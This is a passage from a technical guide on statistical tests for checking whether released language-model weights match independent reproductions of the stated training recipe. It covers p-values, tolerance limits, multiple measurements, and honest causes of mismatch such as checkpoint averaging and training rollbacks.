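
### Why the p-value is never zero

The rank also gives a p-value. Let b be the number of reproductions that score at least as high as the release. For an honest release, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n, so the probability of a value of b or lower is

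p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

If the p-value is b/n, the share of reproductions that score as high as the release, the test rejects true claims too often, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 reproductions and a 5% limit, it rejects the release when b is 0 or 1, which has a 2/21 chance (9.5%) of happening to an honest release. When b is 0, the p-value is zero, even though an honest release has a 1/21 chance of scoring higher than all 20 reproductions.

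The shortcut fails even though b/n is an unbiased estimate of the chance that another honest run would score as high. With 20 runs, sampling error sometimes puts the estimate below 5% when the true chance is higher. Adding 1 to both b and n corrects for this exactly.

Phipson and Smyth trace the exact formulas to papers by Dwass in 1957 and Barnard in 1963, though later textbooks mostly used estimates instead. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives proofs for the related case in which a researcher shuffles the labels of existing data. It also notes that the extra 1s disappear if the original data count as one of the shuffles, which here means counting the release as one of the n + 1 runs.

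### Scoring every run in the same way

The checker often cares how far a run lies from the typical result in either direction. Scoring each run by its distance from the reproductions' average makes the ranks invalid, because the reproductions contribute to that average and the release does not.

For example, two reproductions are always equally far from their midpoint, so the release is further from it than they are whenever it falls outside the interval between them. An honest release is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three runs, so this happens 2/3 of the time, whereas the rank formula gives 1/3. This discrepancy shrinks as the number of reproductions grows, because each one pulls the average towards itself less.

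Kuchibhotla describes two remedies. The checker can measure each run's distance from the average of all n + 1 runs, including the release, since shuffling the labels leaves that average unchanged. Or the checker can set aside some reproductions to define the centre and rank the release only among the others. This keeps the centre independent of the release, but a 5% test needs 19 reproductions in addition to those set aside.

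The same principle applies to statistics that compare two models at a time, such as the KL divergence between their predictions. The checker can score each run, including the release, by its average distance to the others. Suppose there are three reproductions with these distances.

| | A | B | C | Release | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5.3 |
| B | 4 | – | 6 | 8 | 6.0 |
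| C | 5 | 6 | – | 9 | 6.7 |
| Release | 7 | 8 | 9 | – | 8.0 |

The release has the highest average of the four runs, so p = 1/4. The release's distances also raise the averages of A, B and C, but the checker must include them so that all four runs are scored the same way. The checker could also use the median, which one very odd reproduction would affect less. If the measure depends on the order of the two models, as the KL divergence does, the checker can average both directions.

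The three distances that involve the release are the largest of the six. This can happen in up to a quarter of cases where the release is honest. If an honest run happens to end up far from the others, all of its distances grow together. Treating the six distances as independent draws from one distribution ignores this and puts the chance at only 1 in 20, which would wrongly seem to justify rejection at 5%.

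In Kuchibhotla's simple model of such dependence, each quantity is the sum of its own random part and a random part shared by all, so the quantities are exchangeable but not independent. The distances from one release to many reproductions are related in much the same way, with the release as the shared part.

The n(n − 1)/2 distances between n reproductions overlap in the same way. The more strongly the 45 distances between ten runs are correlated, the less precisely they estimate the recipe's average distance. In the worst case, each run adds its own fixed amount to every distance it takes part in. If a single distance has variance v, the average of the 45 distances then has variance v/5, instead of the v/45 it would have if they were independent. The 45 distances estimate the average only as precisely as five independent ones would, and a standard error that ignores the dependence is three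 times too small. With ten reproductions, the smallest possible p-value from the rank test is still 1/11, even though they supply 45 distances.

### What one fixed tolerance guarantees

The rate 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the sets of reproductions the checker might have drawn. A tolerance set at the highest score from 19 particular runs has its own false-rejection rate, which may be well above or below 5%. About 38% of checkers who set a tolerance this way would reject more than 5% of honest releases, and about 14% would reject more than 10%.

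For a single check with fresh reproductions, the average rate is the relevant one. When a checker publishes a tolerance and others reuse it, for example on many fine-tuned models made by the same recipe, that tolerance's own rate matters more, because an unlucky draw of reproductions would affect every later developer.

The statistician Samuel Wilks addressed this kind of problem in *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits* (1941), after the engineer Walter Shewhart had asked how to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. Consider the score that 95% of honest runs would stay below. One run falls below it with probability 0.95, and n independent runs all do so with probability 0.95ⁿ. In every other case, at least one run lies above that score, so a tolerance equal to the highest run accepts at least 95% of honest releases. The checker can therefore have this much confidence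 in the tolerance:

confidence = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Replacing 0.95 with another share gives the other columns below.

| Reproductions | Average false-rejection rate | Confidence that at least 90% of honest releases pass | At least 95% pass | At least 99% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 86% | 62% | 17% |
| 25 | 3.8% | 93% | 72% | 22% |
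| 59 | 1.7% | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |
| 99 | 1.0% | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |
| 299 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Nuclear engineers use this calculation when they simulate reactor accidents. Each simulation takes a lot of computing, its inputs are uncertain, and nobody knows the distribution of the results. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. Engineers usually need 95% confidence that they have covered 95% of results. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, calculate that this takes 58.4 runs. They round down to 58, which gives 94.9% confidence, while engineers normally use 59.

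A valid tolerance can still be much higher than necessary. Pál and Makai simulated 1,000 sets of 58 results from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile was 27.7. The highest result exceeded that value in 949 sets, close to the expected 950, but it ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. If two checkers each trained 58 reproductions of a recipe with such skewed scores, one might accept a release that the other would reject by a wide margin.

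*Statistical considerations on safety analysis* calls this a "remarkable weakness" of the method, because an engineer who repeats the procedure may well find a higher limit. For two sets of equal size, the second limit is higher exactly half the time, by the same symmetry that justifies the rank test. A developer whose release failed could therefore ask for a new set of reproductions and have a good chance of getting a looser tolerance. The two sides should agree beforehand which runs will set the tolerance.

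More runs make the tolerance steadier if the checker uses a lower-ranked score instead of the highest. For the second-highest score, the confidence is

1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

The last term removes the cases in which only one run lies above the 95% point. *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) graphs such results for samples of up to 500. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tests how high the resulting limits are for a bell curve, whose 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Every row below gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of honest releases pass.

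| Runs | Score used as the tolerance | Average height of the limit, in standard deviations | Average false-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 2.31 | 1.7% |
| 93 | Second-highest | 2.12 | 2.1% |
| 124 | Third-highest | 2.03 | 2.4% |
| 153 | Fourth-highest | 1.99 | 2.6% |

Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for their own safety analyses as a compromise between cost and accuracy. The lower limit would also help a checker catch more altered releases, and up to three outlier runs could not set the tolerance by themselves. But reproducing any large model 153 times is impractical, so this approach suits replays of short segments, where a checker can collect hundreds of independent honest results.

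### What a bell curve adds

A checker who assumes honest scores follow a bell curve can get a low false-rejection rate from far fewer runs. The checker then sets the tolerance as a number of standard deviations from the reproductions' average. To choose that number, the checker has to distinguish an interval for the average from an interval for the score of one more run.

With 25 reproductions, the 95% interval for the recipe's true average is

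t / √n = 2.064 / √25 = 0.41

standard deviations on either side of the measured average. As before, t is the cutoff from Student's distribution and s is the reproductions' standard deviation. A single new run varies by a full standard deviation of its own in addition to the error in the average, so its interval is

t × √(1 + 1/n) = 2.064 × √1.04 = 2.10

standard deviations on either side. The release is one run, so the checker needs the wider interval. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues gives the narrower one.

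Using the narrower interval, the one for the average, as the tolerance would reject about 69% of honest releases with 25 reproductions and about 84% with 100. The rejection rate rises because extra runs narrow the interval for the average, while individual runs vary as much as before. For the MultiBERTs' gender-bias scores, whose standard deviation was 0.11, the interval for the average is about ±0.05 and the interval for a new run is about ±0.23.

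Proschan (1952) warned of this confusion in *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*. He wrote that experimenters who expected a sample's average and spread to show where half of future observations would fall "may be seriously deluding themselves", and he tabulated the correct multipliers for a single new observation. The table below compares some of these multipliers with the number of runs a rank test would need for the same rate, when both high and low scores count as failures.

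| False-rejection rate | Limit with 10 runs | Limit with 25 runs | Runs needed for a rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.37 s | 2.10 s | 39 |
| 1% | 3.41 s | 2.85 s | 199 |
| 0.1% | 5.01 s | 3.82 s | 1,999 |

Assuming a bell curve seems to make ten runs equivalent to 1,999, but the runs can't confirm that assumption. No member of a set of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the set's average, so the rate for a limit of 3.41 or 5.01 comes entirely from the bell curve.

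If honest scores are heavy-tailed, that rate may be badly wrong. Suppose the checker knew the recipe's true average and standard deviation and set the limit 3.29 standard deviations from the average. Under a bell curve, 0.1% of honest releases would fail. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, guarantees only that at most 9.2% (1/3.29²) would fail. Few real distributions come close to that worst case, but the checker could not rule out a rate of 1% or 2% from ten runs.

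These limits also control only the average rate. Proschan distinguishes them from limits that cover a stated share of the population with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence that at least 95% of honest releases pass, the multiplier rises from 2.10 to about 2.6 with 25 runs, and from 2.37 to about 3.4 with ten.

Assuming a bell curve is easiest to defend when the limit is loose and the measurement averages many small effects, as validation loss does. At 5%, the checker could report both the rank test and the test that assumes a bell curve. If only the bell-curve test rejects the release, the rejection depends on an assumption that the developer can reasonably dispute.

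### Several measurements at once

Checkers will usually want to measure more than one thing, such as loss, refusals and several benchmarks. If the checker runs ten independent tests with α = 5% and fails the release when any one of them fails, the chance of rejecting an honest release is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Measurements on the same model are often correlated, which changes the figure. It would be 5% if all ten measurements always agreed, and it can't exceed 50%.

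The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. Ten tests at 0.5% each keep the total at or below 5%, no matter how the measurements are related. But a rank test at 0.5% needs 199 reproductions, compared with 19 at 5%.

The shortcut p-value b/n is especially dangerous when a test uses several measurements. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes that compares each gene's result with 1,000 random shuffles. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and multiplying by 30,000 to correct for the number of tests leaves those at zero. With ten measurements and 19 reproductions, an honest release would exceed every reproduction on an average of 0.5 measurements, and no correction would remove the resulting zeros.

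Combining the measurements into a single statistic avoids the need for 199 runs. With 19 reproductions, the checker can proceed as follows.

1. For each measurement, find the average and standard deviation of all 20 runs, including the release.
2. Express each run's score as a number of standard deviations from that average.
3. Record each run's largest deviation across the ten measurements.
4. Fail the release only if its largest deviation is the highest of the 20.

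Every run goes through the same calculation, so an honest release still has a 1/20 chance of ranking first, whether the checker uses ten measurements or a hundred. However, the largest deviation will often come from a measurement with occasional extreme values, so an alteration that shows up only in a steadier measurement may go unnoticed.

*Max-Rank* (2023) proposes a related method that replaces the scores with ranks before taking the maximum, and proves that the result remains exchangeable. Ranks stop one erratic measurement from dominating, but they work poorly with so few runs. If a different run ranks highest on each of the ten measurements, those ten runs tie for the top score, and a release among them gets a p-value of 10/20. To bring that down to 5%, the checker would need 199 reproductions, as with Bonferroni. The method needs fewer runs than Bonferroni only when the same models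 tend to rank highest on several measurements.

Guarantees about a fixed tolerance also weaken when there are several measurements. Pál and Makai warn that testing related outputs separately can lead to wrong decisions about safety, and *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* gives a corrected form of Wilks's formula for two or more outputs. Each limit can reject a different group of honest runs. In the worst case, ten limits, each set at the highest score on its own measurement, reject as large a share of honest runs as one limit set at the tenth-highest score. The checker would then need 311 runs instead of 59 to have 95% confidence that at least 95% of honest releases pass all ten.

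### What many clean trials can bound

When honest trials are cheap, the checker can fix a tolerance and then count how often new honest trials fail. If none of N independent trials fails, the false-rejection rate r is, with 95% confidence, no higher than the value that solves

(1 − r)ᴺ = 0.05

If N trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3/N for large N. The exact limit comes from the same equation as Wilks's, so 59 trials without a failure limit the rate to 5%, and 25 limit it to 11%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the checker would need about three million trials without a failure.

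In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) tried to reach that level with far fewer runs, for a check that detects hardware faults in matrix multiplication. The check computes the sum of each row of the product in two ways, and the two results differ only by rounding if the hardware works correctly. In the 16-bit format Khosla used, the standard formula for rounding error gives no usable limit for sums of 4,096 terms, so Khosla had to set the threshold for a fault from measurements.

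Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications, each with 4,096 rows, which gave about 80 million row differences. Khosla wanted a threshold that at most one fault-free multiplication in a million would exceed. If all the rows are independent, each row can have only about a 1 in 4 billion chance of exceeding it. Khosla therefore fitted a curve to the largest 1% of differences and extended it to that level, which gave a threshold of 3.145 millionths.

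Without the fitted curve, the trials could have supported only a much weaker bound. If none of the 20,000 multiplications had exceeded a threshold fixed beforehand, the false-alarm rate would be at most about 150 per million multiplications. Counting the 80 million rows separately would not improve this bound, because the limit for each row would be about 4,096 times lower, but each multiplication has 4,096 rows in which a false alarm could occur.

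Khosla tested whether the rows were independent by counting how many in each multiplication had differences in the largest 1%. The variance of these counts was 0.985 times the value expected for independent rows. This suggests that fairly large differences occur independently but, as Khosla acknowledges, does not establish independence among the extremely rare differences on which the threshold depends.

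Another result in the study suggests that the threshold is too low. In an earlier pilot of 2,000 fault-free multiplications with the same setup, the largest difference was 3.246 millionths, so at least one difference exceeded the threshold. If the true rate were one in a million, only 0.2% of such pilots would contain any difference that large. The pilot implies, with 95% confidence, a rate of at least 26 in a million. A threshold meant for one case in a million should normally lie above the maxima of both clean samples, of 500 and 2,000 multiplications. Khosla notes that this one lies between them and takes this as a sign that it was not derived from either sample.

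A second curve, fitted to the largest 0.1% of differences, gave a threshold of 3.342 millionths, which the pilot did not exceed. The two thresholds differ by 6%, and Khosla had decided in advance to trust the extrapolation if they agreed within a factor of two. Agreement between two fitted curves is therefore weaker evidence about the false-rejection rate than a count of failures in new trials.

All the measurements came from one type of GPU, and Khosla says the threshold should not be applied to other hardware. A bound from clean trials likewise covers only the conditions those trials sampled. Thousands of segments replayed from a single training run can put an upper bound on the failure rate for further segments of that run, but they count as only one observation of the variation between runs.

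## When honest weights fail the test

A rejection shows only that the release does not look like the reproductions. The developer may have given a false account, or the release may be one of the honest releases that any tolerance rejects by chance. The reproductions may also have gone through a different process from the release. The original BERT is an example, because its reproductions differed from it in known, innocent ways.

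### The original BERT against 25 reproductions

Sellam and colleagues compared BERT with the 25 MultiBERTs on ten tasks. Eight came from GLUE, a collection of language tests, and two were versions of SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a passage. BERT generally matched the MultiBERTs well, but it beat all 25 on QQP, the duplicate-question test, and fell below them on SQuAD. On SQuAD 2.0 the MultiBERTs led by 1.9 to 2.9 points (a 95% interval), with p below 0.001.

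That p-value concerns the average score of the MultiBERTs recipe, not a single run's score. For a single release, the smallest p-value the rank test can give is 1/26, or about 0.04, and that requires the checker to have chosen the task in advance and to count only low scores as suspicious. If high scores count too, an honest release has a 2/26 chance of ranking first or last on each task. Over ten independent tasks, it has a 55% chance of doing so at least once and an 18% chance of doing so at least twice. These figures are rough because scores on related tasks, such as the two versions of SQuAD, tend to be correlated.

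The interval does not show how unusual BERT's score was either. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.26 points. If all of that error came from the seeds, single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.26 × √25, or 1.3 points. BERT's lead of about 2.4 points would then be 1.9 standard deviations, below the limit of 2.10 for a test that assumes a bell curve and uses 25 runs. Some of the error comes from the choice of test questions, so the lead is probably more than 1.9 standard deviations.

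The recipes also differed.

| | Original BERT | MultiBERTs |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Exact dataset unavailable | Newer collection, gathered by the same method |
| Training steps | 1 million, according to the BERT paper | 2 million |
| Sequence length | 128 tokens for 90% of training, then 512 | 512 tokens throughout |
| Tokens processed, calculated from the rows above | 43 billion | 262 billion |

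The MultiBERTs therefore processed about six times as much text, counting repeats. Sellam and colleagues also tried stopping at one million steps. Those models matched BERT on SQuAD but scored lower on GLUE. The models trained for two million steps matched BERT on GLUE but scored higher on SQuAD. Across five seeds, the extra million steps raised MNLI accuracy by 0.7 points (p below 0.001) but had no clear effect on two other GLUE tasks. So one wrong setting can make a release look odd on some tests and normal on others.

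Sellam and colleagues published the longer runs because they thought better models would be more interesting to study. That was sensible for research, but a checker needs the settings closest to the developer's, even if those settings produce worse models. The checker also should not keep adjusting the recipe until the reproductions match the release, because a null distribution built that way would fit a dishonest release too. If some tuning is unavoidable, the checker can tune on one group of measurements and run the test on another.

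The comparison was fairer for the Pythia models, because van der Wal and colleagues could reuse the original code, data and hyperparameters. None of the five original models was an outlier for its size, and the two outliers were both new runs.

### Undisclosed data, settings and software

When a developer omits a detail from the published training recipe, every reproduction lacks it. The reproductions then resemble one another, while the released weights differ from them in whatever the detail affects. Training more reproductions makes this difference clearer but doesn't explain it. The checker needs the complete configuration, the data-processing code and a hash of every data file.

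Few developers publish as much as the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes its release of six language models with 380 checkpoints, logs from 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data. For the later stages of training, the team offers software to regenerate the data. If a checker regenerates the data once and uses it for every reproduction, the reproductions will share quirks that the release lacks, which is the same problem as with BERT. Regenerating the data separately for each reproduction avoids this problem by including the variation between regenerated datasets in the null distribution.

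A change of software version can cause a similar shift. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 BERT models with the original code, but under a newer version of TensorFlow, the library that code was written for. Any change in the library's behaviour would have affected all 25 models in the same way, so it would not show up in the spread between them. To test for this, a checker can train small models under the old and new versions and see whether the two groups differ more than runs within each group do. Developers can avoid the problem by archiving a container image, a frozen copy of all the software used.

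### The best of several runs

If a developer honestly trains k models and publishes the best one, it beats all n reproductions with probability

k / (n + k)

To keep the false-rejection rate at 5%, the checker therefore needs 19 reproductions for each model the developer trained.

| Models the developer chose from | False rejections with 19 reproductions | Reproductions needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
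| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 2 | 10% | 38 |
| 5 | 21% | 95 |
| 10 | 34% | 190 |

Selection shows up as an unusually good score on the measurement the developer used to choose, with more ordinary scores on unrelated measurements. The checker therefore needs to know k, the selection rule, and the rejected candidates' scores, if those scores were kept. The checker can then apply the formula or test a measurement that had little to do with the choice.

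Selection also makes a poor score more suspicious. If the release is the best of five candidates and still scores below all 19 reproductions on the measurement used to select it, all five candidates scored below all 19. For honest runs, the chance of that is 1 in 42,504.

Developers can also select among checkpoints of a single run. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a 120-billion-parameter model, describes a run that continued to step 5184, but the released weights come from step 5161. Over roughly the last hundred steps, the training loss on single batches ranged from 1.520 to 1.862. The report gives the average over the 100 steps before the release, 1.78, on the grounds that the minimum would overstate the model's quality. A checker should apply the same stopping rule and averaging window to each reproduction.

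### Averaged checkpoints

Many released models are averages of several sets of weights. The 7-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) averages three runs that started from the same pretrained model and used the same data in different orders. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models average four runs each, one of which trained on three times as much data as the others. *Limite 1B* (2026) averages three runs that differed in learning rate as well as data order. *Puro-2B* (2026) averages six late checkpoints from one run. The K2 Team averaged four or six checkpoints at the end of pretraining for five of its six models, then trained them further.

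A model made by averaging weights often scores better than the models that went into it. The Limite average beat each of its three components on a mathematics test, and averaging consistently improved the larger OLMo 2 models. If the reproductions are single runs, an averaged release may therefore score slightly above them on many tests at once.

*Souper-Model* (2025) shows roughly how large the effect can be. On a test of calling software functions, about 500 single checkpoints had a mean accuracy of 49.85% and a standard deviation of 4.7 points. About 100 random averages had a mean of 52.75% and a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If both groups follow bell curves, a tolerance that rejects the top 5% of single checkpoints would reject 11% of the averages. A real check could wrongly reject a larger share, because reproductions of one recipe may score much closer together than this study's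 varied checkpoints, and a rise of three points would then stand out more.

The checker can't repair this by averaging reproductions that started from different seeds. When Kim and colleagues averaged independently pretrained models, the result performed close to chance. Each reproduction has to repeat the whole procedure, including the branching and averaging. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, that means one pretraining run followed by three shorter runs. If the developer has published the component checkpoints, the checker can also average them and compare the result with the release, which requires no training. Any difference beyond rounding means the description of the averaging step is wrong.

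### Restarts and manual interventions

Large training runs are usually interrupted. In *K2-Horizon*, a restart resumes from the latest checkpoint, and a rollback resumes from an earlier one. All six pretraining runs had at least one rollback. The 375-billion-parameter model had 40, of which 35 followed loss spikes, and the largest discarded 4,217 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model had 43, one of which discarded 22,124 steps.

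Developers also change the data or settings when training runs into trouble. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team training Google's PaLM saw about 20 spikes, and each time went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that seemed responsible. The developers of OPT, another large language model, lowered the learning rate before restarting. Other changes are planned, as when the K2 Team, partway through pretraining the 375-billion-parameter model, changed the data mixture, discarded the optimizer's state and again raised the learning rate from near zero.

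For a run claim, a replay has to include each of these events at the right step. If one is missing, the reproduction error is usually small at first and then rises suddenly at one segment. The developer's log should therefore list every resumption, skipped batch and changed setting. It should also identify each checkpoint unambiguously. The K2 Team, for example, restarted its step counter when it changed the data, so a checker could easily compare the wrong pair of checkpoints.

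A recipe claim needs the rule behind the interventions, because a reproduction with a new seed will have problems at different steps. Copying the original list of skipped batches would not help. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping high-loss batches only postponed the spikes, and suggests that the cause lies in the state of the weights and optimizer. The K2 Team's monitor applies a written rule that rolls the run back if the loss stays above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeds 1.2 at least once. But these thresholds suit the loss level of one run, and engineers decided when to roll back further. If no rule captures their decisions, someone who has not seen the release's scores could make similar decisions for the reproductions. If that isn't possible, the checker may have to settle for a segment claim.

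If the reproductions omit the developer's repairs, some may have loss spikes that widen the null distribution, as the two PolyPythias outliers would. The release may still look unusual because its developer changed the data or learning rate during training.

Even a segment claim has a selection problem. Near step 199,555, the loss in the K2 Team's largest run spiked from about 0.9 to about 18. The team repeatedly resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within a few steps. Training got past the spike only after the team rolled back to step 196,000. The published history contains the successful attempt, so a checker who replayed an equally unstable segment once might well hit a spike and find a huge reproduction error in an honest record.

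*K2-V2* (2025), which covers an earlier model from the same team, describes reconstructing a "clean" run from the chain of checkpoints that led to the final weights. The checker can replay segments using only this chain, but also needs the abandoned attempts to know how often honest replays fail. Where training is unstable, the checker can replay each segment several times and keep the closest result, if the tolerance comes from honest segments treated the same way.

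### Who runs the reproductions

The developer may be the only party with enough hardware to reproduce a very large model. But a developer who supplies the null distribution can widen it. If the tolerance is the highest score among 19 reproductions, one deliberately careless run can raise the tolerance as far as the developer likes. More subtly, the developer can train many honest runs and submit only the most scattered ones.

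A few reproductions by the checker would not expose a padded range, since honest runs fall inside it even more often than inside a fair one. Controlling how the developer produces the runs is more effective. The two sides can agree on the number of runs and the code beforehand, and the checker can choose the seeds. The developer submits every run, including failures, with its checkpoints and logs. The checker replays randomly chosen segments to confirm that the runs followed the recipe.

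A hostile checker can make honest weights fail by dropping outlying runs or using one regenerated dataset for every run, either of which narrows the null distribution. The developer should therefore have access to the checker's logs and checkpoints too.

### From a rejection to an accusation

A dispute in South Korea shows how a similarity score can mislead when there is no null distribution to compare it with. On January 1, 2026, Seokhyun Ko, head of the startup PsionicAI, wrote on LinkedIn that Upstage's model Solar Open 100B was derived from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in a government project that required models trained from scratch. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between certain LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers inside a network.

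Upstage's chief executive, Sunghoon Kim, replied that any two such models would score highly on this measure. High scores are expected because these parameters usually start at 1. If training leaves them scattered around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.18, two unrelated sets will have a cosine similarity of about 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or 96.9%. Measuring a few pairs of unrelated models would have shown whether 96.8% was unusual. Digital Today reports that Upstage disclosed its training logs and checkpoints at a livestreamed briefing on January 2. Ko apologised the next day, saying he had gone public before further cross-checking.

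A checker whose test rejects a release can work through the following steps, which begin with the cheapest.

1. **Check the files and scores.** Confirm the hash of the release and score it again alongside the reproductions, with the same software, prompts and number format. Do not rely on published scores. Some of those for two K2-Horizon models, for example, come from later checkpoints.
2. **Check the statistics.** Count every measurement tried, and make sure that the p-value applies to a single release and not to the recipe's average.
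3. **Check the reproductions.** Compare their logs with the recipe, and look for runs that stopped at the wrong step or that someone excluded after seeing the results.
4. **Question the developer privately.** Ask about data, software, discarded candidates, averaging and interventions. Get the answers in writing before revealing which measurement failed, so that the developer can't tailor an explanation to it.
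5. **Test the explanation.** Treat an amended recipe as a new claim, and record that the first one failed. Predict which scores the correction should change and in which direction, then train fresh reproductions.
6. **Replay segments.** If checkpoints exist, replay several segments more than once, including those around any recorded intervention. A large error that recurs only at certain segments narrows the search.
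7. **Look for evidence of a particular falsehood.** If borrowed weights are a possibility, the independence test of Zhu and colleagues can compare the release with likely sources. It cannot rule out all copying, because it counts two models as independent if their starting weights were, even when one learned from the other's outputs.
8. **Publish no more than the evidence supports.** Give the developer time to respond, then release the reproductions, the test plan and the developer's answers. If no specific falsehood has come to light, the finding is that the release does not match reproductions of the stated recipe, for reasons still unknown.

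## False acceptances and the trade-off with false rejections

A careful follow-up protects honest developers whose releases fail, but nobody follows up a release that passes. The checker therefore also needs to know β, the rate at which altered releases pass. The checker cannot estimate β from reproductions, which show only how honest scores vary. That variation is enough to set a tolerance for a chosen α, but β also depends on how far an alteration moves the score.

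### Specifying the alteration

Kyonka's *Tutorial*, a guide to power analysis for small studies, starts from the highest error rates a researcher can tolerate and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. For a release, the effect is a specific alteration, such as taking 5% of the training text from an undisclosed source. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, includes such a minimum in its definition of a valid check, which counts a training record as false only if its data or hyperparameters differ from the true ones by at least a stated amount.

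Suppose that high scores are suspicious and honest scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The tolerance is then

μ + z(1−α) × σ

where z(1−α) is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability α. It is 1.645 for α = 5%, 2.326 for 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%. Suppose also that the alteration raises every score by Δ (here a shift, not the margin of an equivalence test). The tolerance then lies z(1−α) − Δ/σ standard deviations above the altered models' mean, and an altered release passes if it scores below that point:

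β = Φ(z(1−α) − Δ/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. The table shows the resulting false-acceptance rates.

| Shift, Δ | β at α = 5% | β at α = 1% | β at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 74% | 91% | 98% |
| 2σ | 36% | 63% | 86% |
| 3σ | 9% | 25% | 54% |
| 4σ | 1% | 5% | 18% |

For a shift of 2σ, cutting false rejections from 5% to 0.1% raises false acceptances from 36% to 86%. Keeping both rates at 5% requires a shift of 3.3σ, and keeping both at 1% requires 4.7σ.

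In the MultiBERTs, extra training on text with swapped pronouns lowered the gender-bias score by 0.162 on average. Honest models' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the shift was about 1.5 standard deviations. If the altered models' scores had the same spread, a test at α = 5% would pass about 57% of them.

To estimate Δ for a new alteration, the checker has to train altered models, and a few runs give only a rough value. Suppose the mean scores of ten honest and five altered models, all trained separately, differ by 2σ. The 95% confidence interval for the true shift runs from about 0.8σ to 3.2σ, so at α = 5% the true β could be anywhere from 6% to 80%. The formula also fails if the alteration changes the spread of the scores as well as their mean.

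### Why few reproductions raise β

The formula treats μ and σ as known, but a checker has to estimate them from the reproductions. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. *The R package singcar* (Rittmo and McIntosh) describes software that runs such comparisons and calculates their power. The test is the same as the bell-curve test of one new run, with a patient in place of the release. In one example, a patient scores two standard deviations below the healthy mean. With 16 healthy people and α = 5%, the test has a power of 58.2%, compared with 63.9% if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly.

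The same calculation gives these false-acceptance rates for a release shifted by 2σ.

| Reproductions | β at α = 5% | β at α = 1% | β at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 92% | 99% |
| 5 | 55% | 85% | 98% |
| 10 | 45% | 76% | 95% |
| 25 | 40% | 68% | 91% |
| Mean and spread known exactly | 36% | 63% | 86% |

Having few reproductions weakens the test most when α is low. With ten reproductions and α = 0.1%, the test catches only one altered release in 20.

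Ignoring the uncertainty in the estimated mean and spread reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Rittmo and McIntosh report that researchers once compared patients with small groups as if the group's mean and spread were exact. Small samples underestimate the spread more often than they overestimate it, so this produced too many false alarms. A checker who set the tolerance 1.645 sample standard deviations above the average of five reproductions would reject about 10% of honest releases instead of the intended 5%.

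The rank test has only slightly less power here than the test that assumes a bell curve. With 19 reproductions, it passes 44% of releases shifted by 2σ, compared with 41% for the other test.

Beyond a certain point, extra reproductions barely help, because the release is still a single run with its own random variation. When Rittmo and McIntosh used their software to find how many healthy people would give 60% power in the same example, it stopped at 15, with a power of 57.8%, because each further person would add less than half a percentage point. To lower β much further at the same α, the checker needs a statistic on which the alteration stands out more, such as a score on the affected items instead of an average diluted by unaffected ones. Equivalence testing would not add power either, though it would make a shortage of reproductions count against the developer.

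### How often a rejection is right

The probability that a rejected release was altered depends on α, β and the *base rate*, the share of all tested releases that are altered. Suppose a checker knows the exact mean and spread of honest scores and tests 10,000 releases, 100 of which have an alteration that shifts the score by 2σ.

| α | Altered releases rejected | Honest releases rejected | Rejections that are right | Passing releases that are altered |
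|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 37 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 27% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 14 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | 58% | 0.9% |

At α = 5%, about eight out of nine rejected releases are honest. Even if the test had enough power to catch all 100 altered releases, only 17% of its rejections would be correct, because the 495 false rejections would remain. A stricter α makes rejections more trustworthy, but it also lets more altered releases pass. At α = 0.1%, a pass lowers the chance that a release is altered only from 1% to 0.9%.

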